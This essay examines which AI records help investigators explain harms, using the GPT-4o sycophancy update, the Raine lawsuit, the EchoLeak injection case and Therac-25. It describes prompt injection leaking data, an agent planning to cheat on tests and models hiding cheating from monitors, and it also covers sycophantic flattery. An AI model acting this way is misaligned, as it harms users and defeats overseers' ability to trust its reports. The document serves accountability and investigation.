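# AI documentation for investigators and for the public: which records explain why a harm occurred

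## What the public is told about an AI system and what an investigator needs

AI documentation is the set of records that describe what a developer built an artificial intelligence system to do, how the system performed in tests, which version was running on a given day and what that version did. Some of these records are *public documentation*, which a developer publishes for anyone to read. They include model cards, system cards, labels and public summaries. Others are *investigator-facing documentation*, the logs, version histories, test files and internal reports that people write or keep so that a regulator, an accident investigator or a court can establish what happened and why.

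The public and investigators use records about an AI system at different times. A clinic choosing dictation software wants to know, before anything has gone wrong, whether the product is fit for purpose. It can work with averages, such as an error rate of one in a thousand, and judge whether they are good enough. An investigator has to explain a particular error after it has caused harm, and the average is little help with that. The investigator is looking for one or more *root causes*, which are factors in design, training, deployment or management without which the harm would probably not have happened.

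### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages for every released machine learning model. Buyers of electronic components already had datasheets listing measured performance under different test conditions, but buyers of models had little of the kind. The proposal was a response to errors that people discovered only once a product was in use. For example, commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who then worked with other researchers to show that such errors disproportionately affected groups such as darker-skinned women.

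"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes the *model card*, a short public document on a trained model's intended use, test results and limits. The card has nine sections. Model details cover the developer, date, version, type of model and licence. Intended use covers the purposes and users the developer had in mind, and the uses to avoid. Factors are whatever might change performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the light. The next four sections cover the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data and the results, which the developer breaks down by group and by combinations of groups. The last two cover ethical considerations and caveats. One of the paper's two sample cards is for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its breakdown shows that when the program labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for anyone else.

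Mitchell and colleagues list seven kinds of reader for a model card, including model developers, software engineers, policymakers, organisations considering a purchase and people affected by a model's output. They do not list accident investigators. The closest is the affected person, who might use a card to "pursue remedies". The most useful field for that person is probably the version number, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted partly so that people could match known bugs to the right release. The proposal otherwise gives developers considerable discretion over what to disclose. They need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and they can reduce the section on training data to basic facts about how groups are distributed in it. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they wanted outside audits and adversarial testing alongside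 it.

### The system card

A *system card* is a longer public report that a developer issues with a major AI release, describing the tests run, the risks found and the safeguards added. It grew out of the model card and covers the product around the model as well as the model itself. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, dated 3 September 2026, illustrates how much the form has grown from two pages.

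After a safety overview, the chapter on model data and training takes up about a page, and the one on OpenAI's internal use of the model takes up less. The next chapters are on harmful requests (with a separate part on users under 18), on *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards) and *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), on health, and on false statements. Alignment, which here includes whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users, runs from page 20 to page 43. Monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misconduct, takes up the next 28 pages. The chapter after that is "Preparedness", OpenAI's name for its assessment of severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities under this heading. Two outside testers,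 the UK AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research, have their own sections in the September card.

Results by sex, age or skin type were central to the original model card proposal, but since 2018 they have almost disappeared from the headings. Tests of the model's behavior have replaced them, such as how it replies to the user when its search tool is broken, or whether it exploits a security hole that testers planted as bait. These tests resemble incidents, so a system card is more useful to an investigator than a model card was. But they show only how a model tends to behave over many trials, and nobody can identify the cause of one bad answer from that tendency.

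Cards also change after publication. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and repeats many of the same headings. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the card's changelog begins two days later. Most of the entries correct the document itself: the wrong model name on some figures, a wrong setting for one benchmark, British spellings. An investigator who asks for a change log wants a list of what the developer changed in the product.

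Public cards are still useful because anybody can read one and object. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz published his reading of the GPT-6.2 card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), four days after the card's release. Ten days before that post, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he had contested Anthropic's handling of one threat model under a heading that began "We Are Being Gaslit Here". An investigator's file may have only a handful of readers, and they may lack the expertise to judge it. Cards also seem to affect what people choose. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, reports a moderate effect on downloads.

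A card also records what the developer claimed. Mowshowitz remarks that a lot has to be in a system card "in case something goes wrong", and this record is as useful to outsiders as to the developer. If a company has published a test result or stated that a safeguard works, a court or a journalist can compare a later event with that claim. Dated results also let readers compare versions. The second sample card from 2018 covers a program that scores comments for toxicity. It shows that the first version performed badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already found, and that a later version did better.

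### The records behind the cards

An invented case shows what the other records add. A software firm runs a chatbot for a pharmacy chain. One fever medicine comes as a syrup and as drops, and the drops are twice as strong. A father writes that he has the drops and his child weighs 12 kilograms, and asks how much to give. The chatbot replies "6 ml", which is the right dose of the syrup but twice the right dose of the drops. The child ends up in hospital.

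| Record | What it is | What it would contain here |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Short public document on a trained model's intended use, test results and limits | "Not for medical advice"; a score on medical exam questions |
| System card | Longer public report on tests, risks and safeguards | A chapter on health answers; a description of the filter that screens replies |
| Technical file | The detailed record of design, testing and risk analysis that a maker keeps for a regulator or submits to one | 400 trial questions about doses, none on a medicine with two strengths; a risk analysis that lists "wrong strength" as a hazard |
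| Incident report | A notice to an authority, or to the public, that a system caused or nearly caused harm | The date, the product, the child's injury, a suspected cause |
| Event log | A time-stamped record that a system makes automatically of its inputs, outputs and actions | 21:04:11, question received; 21:04:13, search returns the syrup leaflet; 21:04:16, filter passes the reply; 21:04:17, reply sent |
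| Transcript | The full record of one AI run, including instructions, outputs, tool use and any written reasoning | The father's message with the word "drops" in it; the text of the syrup leaflet; the model's working from 12 kg to 6 ml |
| Change record | A dated list of alterations to a model, its instructions or its safeguards, with reasons | Six days earlier, the firm deleted an instruction to ask which strength the customer has, to shorten conversations |

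The transcript includes the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This suggests that the model relied on the wrong leaflet. The change record suggests why nothing corrected the slip. To find out whether the deleted instruction mattered, an investigator would need a *replay*, which means running the same model again in a copy of the original situation to see whether, and when, it repeats the behaviour. Suppose the model answers "6 ml" in forty of fifty runs under that evening's conditions, and in none once the investigator restores the instruction. The deletion is then a root cause, and neither card records it.

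### Five questions

A full explanation of a harm has to answer these questions:

1. What did the system do, and in what order?
2. Which version and settings were running?
3. Why did it behave as it did?
4. Why did safeguards and people not stop it?
5. What did the developer know beforehand?

In the pharmacy case, the event log and the transcript establish the order of events. The model version can be hard to identify, because the same model can run under more than one name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. The transcript, the change record and the replay together explain the behaviour. The log shows that the filter passed the reply. An investigator also needs the filter's design to learn that it screens for forbidden subjects but does not check doses,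 and the firm's procedures to learn that no pharmacist reviews replies at night. The risk analysis shows part of what the firm knew, since it records the danger of confusing the two strengths. The rest may be in emails about the deletion, which a technical file does not have to include.

### Which information tests which cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) identify the records an investigator needs when the system is an *agent*, an AI that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a bank account. They draw on aviation and other fields where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and they sort the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

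System factors come from how the developer built the agent, and they stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the *system prompt* (instructions the developer supplies for every use) and the *scaffolding* (ordinary code that assembles the model's input, passes its commands to tools and filters the results). In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

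Contextual factors are specific to the situation in which the agent was working. The task may be vague, conflict with other instructions, or be too large for the time and money allowed. A tool may be out of service, faulty, insecure or more powerful than the job requires, or the agent may be unable to see its error messages. Information may be behind a paywall, be false, or come from an attacker.

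Cognitive errors come last in the chain and occur as the agent handles the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. Their example is a coding assistant adding card payments to a website. It might overlook a payment route already in the code, or fail to understand that a subscription means billing the customer every month. It might build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists, or leave out the error handling. They use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming a humanlike mind behind them.

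One incident can involve all of these. If an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden commands, the page is a contextual factor, the weak input filtering is a system factor, and the agent's failure to tell commands from content is a cognitive error. Each needs a different fix, made by different people.

Ezell and colleagues then match 18 kinds of information to the causes each can help investigators test. User prompts, outside content and all information about the tools are relevant to context. System prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, change logs and artefacts such as the scaffolding code are relevant to system factors. Only five kinds are relevant to cognitive errors: the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, log metadata such as timestamps, the exact configuration, and access to the model itself. The last two are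 useful mainly for reconstructing the event. A public card can help investigators examine system factors, but it contains nothing about the run in question that would expose a cognitive error.

Of the records listed, a model's written reasoning is the most tempting to rely on and needs the most care. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and OpenAI researchers found that penalising models for thoughts about cheating can lead them to hide the cheating. An investigator therefore has to check the chain of thought against the log of actions and, where possible, a replay.

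Much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what incident reports should include from what developers and the companies that deploy their agents should keep and hand over on request.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing private | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers |
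| System documentation | A link to the public card; the exact version; harmless settings such as the random seed | Architecture, training methods and data, test results, risk measures; a change log for each new model version |
| Tools | Name, version, powers, instructions and access requirements of each tool | What the agent did or tried to do with it, what came back, whose credentials it used, the tool's state before, during and after, and any errors |

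For severe incidents, they add secure access to the scaffolding code and the model's internals, in the same version and runtime environment as when the incident occurred. The evaluation organisation METR has written its own list of the access investigators need. European and American law now requires developers to keep some of these records.

The records an investigator needs may be deleted before the investigation begins. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues accept a limited default period, for reasons of privacy and cost, as long as developers extend it when an incident needs further investigation. They also make it a condition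 that developers keep logs longer from the start where agents handle people's money or accounts.

They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers showed in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. An outsider can tell from the public advisories that the scaffolding neither caught the malicious email nor stopped the data from leaving. But an outsider can't tell, without the logs and the reasoning, whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. An outsider also can't judge whether the fix was adequate.

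The three groups of factors in Ezell and colleagues' framework have no obvious place for management's role. The aviation scheme they cite as a model has four levels, and the top two are organisational influences and unsafe supervision. If a company released an agent over its testers' objections, that decision would be neither a system factor in their sense, nor context, nor a cognitive error, and it may be the most important fact in the case. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, come closer when they ask developers to preserve the organisational context: the safeguards they had documented, the risks they had assumed, who oversaw the system, and who approved changes or could escalate a concern. Finding out what the developer knew beforehand depends largely on records like these.

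### What a first incident report can carry

Investigations often start with much less information. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, and a person who reports a harm may know little about the system. The report form that Sidhu and colleagues propose allows for this by letting the reporter mark some entries as known, estimated or unknown. These entries are the dates when the incident began, when somebody detected it and when the system returned to normal, as well as the numbers of people affected and the economic damage. The form also has fields for the model's name and version, its intended and actual use, its known limitations and the kind of harm.

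The description of the event should cover "observable system behaviour" and leave out causal explanations. In a separate part, the reporter describes suspected causal factors and ticks boxes such as "data issue", "user behaviour", "governance or policy gaps" or "unknown". This separation is sensible because later readers may otherwise mistake a first guess about the cause for an observation.

The father in the pharmacy case could fill in the date, the reply he got and his child's injury, but not the model version. The software firm could give the version, and it might tick "system issue" and mention the deleted instruction if it had already found the connection and chose to report it. But the form has no field for the transcript, the event log, the change record or earlier test results. Follow-up reports use the same form, even though they are supposed to add technical detail and a fuller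 causal analysis. That detail would have to go into a free-text box, or an investigator would have to ask for it separately.

A completed form therefore gives some information about what happened and which version was running, along with suspicions about why. It covers safeguards and prior knowledge only in one optional box, for known limitations and safety measures. Even a brief early report is useful, because it alerts somebody who can ask the developer to stop deleting records. If the firm kept its logs for 30 days, for example, a report would have to arrive within that time to save the transcript, however thorough it was.

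## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: public documents, the company's own account and court records

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT. Over the following weekend, users posted examples of it flattering them, a fault usually called *sycophancy*. OpenAI later acknowledged that the sycophancy had also included validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the version on 28 April and published two explanations within a week. Readers can therefore compare what the public could read before the failure with what OpenAI knew.

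### What the public could read beforehand

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch and more than eight months before the April 2025 update. Most of it is about the model's voice, which was new. OpenAI tested whether the model would imitate the user's voice, identify a speaker from a recording, or behave differently with different accents. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, looked for problems from March to June 2024.

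OpenAI rated the severe risks as low except for persuasion, where the model's text reached the bottom of the "medium" band. Persuasion tests measure whether a model can change someone's political opinion. A sycophantic model does nearly the opposite by endorsing the opinion the person already has, and the main text of the card reports no test for that.

The nearest passage is a short section on emotional reliance. OpenAI had noticed early users talking to the model as if they had a bond with it, saying, for example, "This is our last day together." It called these remarks apparently benign and said it would study their effects over longer periods. A careful reader in 2024 could therefore have learned that OpenAI knew people were becoming attached to the model and had not yet measured the consequences.

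OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running list of updates to ChatGPT, are the closest thing to a public change record. The entry for 25 April 2025 lists better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", intended to make the model more proactive. It does not describe how OpenAI had changed the training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the company gave no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify. The technology site BGR complained that OpenAI had not explained how or why it improved the model.

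OpenAI had already given a reason for such thin notes. In August 2024 it told users that it would like to describe exactly how a new version's answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. This is a fair reason for not describing effects but a weaker excuse for leaving out causes, because a developer knows which training signals it has added even if it can't yet measure their effects.

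Outsiders also had little chance to find the fault by testing. OpenAI had released the March version of GPT-4o to developers through its API, which lets a program send a model thousands of prompts. The April version was available only in ChatGPT at first, according to Neowin, so outsiders had to try prompts in the app, and they had only a few days to do so before the rollback. Running the faulty version now would require OpenAI's help.

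### Two explanations in one week

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It said that the company had tried to improve the model's default personality and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as something OpenAI generally uses in training. A reader could have suspected that the ratings were involved, but could not have learned from this account that the update used them in a new way.

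OpenAI published its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May, and it was much more informative. In a post with the same title, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

According to the second account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They included changes to memory, fresher data and a new signal based on user feedback from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

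Training with reward signals works roughly like this:

1. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, and trains it further on examples of good answers.
2. It then gives the model a prompt and has it write responses.
3. Several reward signals score each response. They can reflect whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it.
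4. The training process combines the scores, giving some signals more weight than others.
5. It adjusts the model so that responses with high totals become more likely and those with low totals less likely.

After many rounds, the model shifts towards replies with higher weighted totals. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes a candid reply and a flattering one. The numbers below are invented, and the ratings are predictions of what users would think of each reply.

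| Reply | Primary signal | User rating | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Both replies, and their scores on both signals, are the same in the last two columns. But once ratings count for more than 37.5% of the total, training favours the flattering reply. A useful signal can thus do damage by diluting another one. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI pointed out, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them.

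OpenAI did not publish the real weights or explain what its primary signal measured. It said cautiously that each change "may have played a part" and that the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. The memory feature had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The ratings are therefore a plausible root cause, but no outsider can confirm it. The obvious test would be to retrain the same version without the new signal and compare the two.

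### Why the checks did not stop the launch

OpenAI's pre-launch checks consisted of automated tests, hands-on testing by staff, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The automated test results looked good, but none of the automated tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, as it had promised in the system card, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

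The trial users seemed to like the new version, but this was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's measures in such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to earn good ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if it has other faults.

Only the staff who tried the model by hand noticed anything wrong. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch, which it called "the wrong call".

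I think this is the most valuable disclosure in the account because it concerns a management decision that no test result or log of the model's outputs would have revealed. It is also easier to believe because the company made the admission against its own interest.

OpenAI's own account of the update leaves out how many testers objected, who overruled them and how large the trial was, so an investigator would still want the testers' notes and the record of the launch decision.

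OpenAI also promised that its notes on smaller updates would explain known limitations. It has kept this promise unevenly. In its June 2025 release notes, OpenAI listed known faults in a new voice mode and explained that it had withdrawn a version of the o4-mini model because monitoring tools had detected more content flags. But the entries for several updates to ChatGPT's tone in early 2026 describe only improvements. On 4 February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a change on 10 January had accidentally reduced how long one model spent thinking. For the 25 days in between, anyone investigating a bad answer from that model would have had no public record of the change.

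### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August, claiming wrongful death, negligence and product defects. Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The *First Amended Complaint* (Matthew and Maria Raine, 2025) still quotes OpenAI's apology for that update as an admission that GPT-4o was sycophantic, though the apology is evidence about a later version than those Adam used. OpenAI updated GPT-4o at least three times during the months Adam used it, so an investigator would have to match each conversation to the version running that day.

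The family found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. According to the complaint, the conversations began in September 2024 with schoolwork, then turned to loneliness and later to suicidal thoughts. The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods, encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They say ChatGPT's role would have remained hidden without this copy of the chats.

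They also allege that OpenAI's automatic moderation, which scores messages for signs of self-harm and other dangers, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The last photograph Adam uploaded allegedly scored 0%, although the family considers it the clearest warning.

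The parents present these scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. But Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* shows that the same counts of flagged messages were already in the original complaint, before a court could have ordered OpenAI to hand anything over. Lawyers with a copy of the chats could have calculated such scores afterwards, because OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers. Scores calculated later would show only what the tool was able to detect, while scores from OpenAI's own event log would show what its systems detected while Adam was alive. An investigator would also need to know what a flag was supposed to trigger and whether any employee saw one. The parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

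OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public cannot read them. In December it added that the family wanted only some of them to stay sealed.

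Adam's parents count 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide, and OpenAI counts the times ChatGPT referred him to help. Both figures could be right, since a reply that recommends a helpline also mentions suicide. A reader would need the full transcript to see whether the referrals continued in the final weeks and what came after them. But no transcript can establish what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, so the court will probably need other evidence about his life.

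### Public documents as evidence in the case

The parents also cite OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5, a later model, as evidence against the company. The card, published in August 2025, includes scores for GPT-4o. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% in a self-harm category on single-prompt tests but 73.5% on longer conversations. The parents infer that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single prompts. This probably goes too far, because the GPT-4o card describes outside testers holding conversations of several turns. The drop in the score still matters because Adam's conversations went on for months.

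On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It said it had learned this over time but gave no date. The parents allege that it had known about the weakness and concealed it. Dated test results and internal messages could show whether they are right.

The parents also base an argument on changes to the Model Spec. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to keep listening, and that in February 2025 it removed the subject from its list of disallowed content. They add that Adam's use rose steeply afterwards. The timing is suggestive, but the Model Spec describes only how OpenAI intends its models to behave. An investigator would need the training records and system prompts to connect a change in the document to a particular reply,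 and ideally a replay under the old and new instructions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a faithful replay depends on the company having kept the right versions of the model and what ChatGPT had stored in its memory about Adam.

The complaint gives less detail about the company's decisions. The parents rely on press reports and remarks by former staff to allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch before a Google event. The defendants include up to ten unnamed employees who allegedly took part in the decision, and the parents say they will name these employees once they identify them.

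### What the courts have added so far

*Discovery*, when each side can demand the other's documents, could fill these gaps, but it has been slow to start. At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to handle Raine together with similar lawsuits, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases and reported that they were on hold until a trial judge was assigned. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 and listed shared discovery among the issues the joint proceeding would address.

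*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints filed over two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, so its public statements are themselves in dispute. They also cite whistleblowers to argue that the company knew of the dangers. In Raine, the public record still seems to consist mostly of the chats and the two sides' interpretations of them. OpenAI's internal records of how it trained, tested and approved GPT-4o would add more. The second sycophancy account is still a better guide to that process than anything in the Raine complaint.

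### What the Federal Trade Commission asked for

A regulator can demand information without waiting for a lawsuit. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sent orders to seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

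The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they process what users type and generate replies, and how they develop and approve characters. It also asked how they test and monitor for harm before and after release, and what they do to reduce it, especially for children. Finally, it asked what they tell users and parents about risks, how they enforce age limits and other rules, and how they use or share personal information from conversations.

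The list gives a fair idea of what a regulator could not find in public documents. The question about engagement is relevant to the April update, because a company that profits from engagement has a reason to reward replies that people enjoy. The question about monitoring after release is relevant to the flags in Raine. But the questions are about a company's general practice, so even complete answers would not explain what happened to one user. The FTC would need the logs of that user's conversations to explain it.

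### The privacy objection to keeping logs

Those logs are also some of the most private records a company can hold. Their privacy became an issue in a copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers had brought against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The publishers wanted to search the output for copies of their articles. OpenAI, which normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. A district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, but it had to retain those it had already saved.

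OpenAI's objection was strong. The order covered hundreds of millions of people to find evidence about a few publishers' articles, and anything a company stores can leak or be sought in another legal demand. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. But chats without names can still include what people wrote about their family or health, and Adam Raine's conversations show how personal that can be.

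His case also shows how deletion can destroy evidence. His parents had a copy of his chats only because he had left one. If he had deleted the chats on the day he died, OpenAI's normal 30-day period for keeping deleted chats would have ended on 11 May, two days before Wang's order and more than three months before his parents sued.

A company could avoid such a loss without retaining every conversation for a long time. Ezell and colleagues proposed a short default retention period for agents, extended after an incident, and this would suit chatbots too. The company could also keep conversations with repeated high-confidence flags for longer than others, or keep a record of the model version, the flags and any action taken, without the text. Such a record would still be sensitive, since a self-harm flag reveals something about a person, but it would expose far less than the conversation. It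 would also show what OpenAI's systems did at the time, which the family's copy of the chats cannot.

### How typical the gaps are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates AI developers on how much they disclose about their main models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. OpenAI scored 35, Anthropic 46 and Google 41, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. IBM scored 95, which shows that extensive disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to businesses.

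The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and with what effects. By these scores, OpenAI's silence about the April update was fairly ordinary for the industry. But the index measures only public documentation, so a company's score doesn't show whether it keeps the records an investigator needs. A company with a high score could still delete the logs of a fatal conversation after 30 days.

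## Therac-25: radiation overdoses and the documents the FDA demanded

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Its software used no machine learning, but the case is one of the fullest records of what happens when a maker has few documents to hand over. The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repeatedly told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then spent more than a year asking AECL for a satisfactory repair plan. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from court depositions, letters and FDA memos. According to *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later version of the same account, there was never an official investigation.

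The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons, for shallow tumours, or with X-rays, for deeper ones. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, and a cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays. The filter absorbed so much that the beam needed about 100 times the current of an electron treatment. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. It also had a third position, with a mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient. The beam was never supposed to come on in that position.

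The main danger was that the machine could fire a strong beam while the turntable was in the wrong position. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software to prevent it.

A typical single dose was about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation that the hospitals used.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome | First explanation |
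|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | None; AECL said the suspected fault was impossible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November | A faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Chronic ulcer, later scarring | "Cause unknown" |
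| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died five months later | An electric shock |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later | A software error |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April | A second software error |

### What the operator could look up

In March 1986 the operator at Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and went back down the screen, which displayed "beam ready". When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also displayed "treatment pause", which meant a minor fault, and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. The operator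 could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was out of order.

A sheet on the side of the machine defined Malfunction 54 as "dose input 2". The operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes, and the maintenance manual listed their numbers without explaining them. An AECL technician later testified that "dose input 2" meant a dose that was either too high or too low. Leveson adds that AECL had expected only its own developers to use these messages.

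An entry in the manual would have given the operator a reason to stop, but she might still not have known that the patient had received too much radiation. The display indicated an underdose because the intense beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured it. She had also learned to expect harmless faults. During her training, she had heard about "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

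Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not produce a Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, later said AECL had also told him that it knew of no other overdoses. An independent firm looked for an electrical fault and found none, so the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. The second Tyler accident happened four days later.

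### How Hager and the operator reproduced the fault

The same operator was at the console and had again corrected "x" to "e". She got Malfunction 54 again, but this time the intercom worked and she heard the patient moaning. Hager took the machine out of service at once. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and Hager repeated it until the message reappeared. Leveson and Turner report that editing speed was the key factor. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to cause the fault at will.

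Hager then measured the dose. His first reading was about 804 rads, but he realised that the sensor had reached its limit. After adjusting his equipment, he found that the true dose was above 4,000 rads. An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error. The engineer succeeded only after Hager told him to type quickly. According to Huff's *Therac-25 Timeline*, Hager spent that weekend on the phone explaining his findings to the company. AECL's own measurement was 25,000 rads.

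Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, later found the same error in the Therac-20. His centre used its machine for teaching, and fuses blew whenever a new class of students started editing treatments in unusual ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam each time, so the error was only a nuisance.

### The editing race

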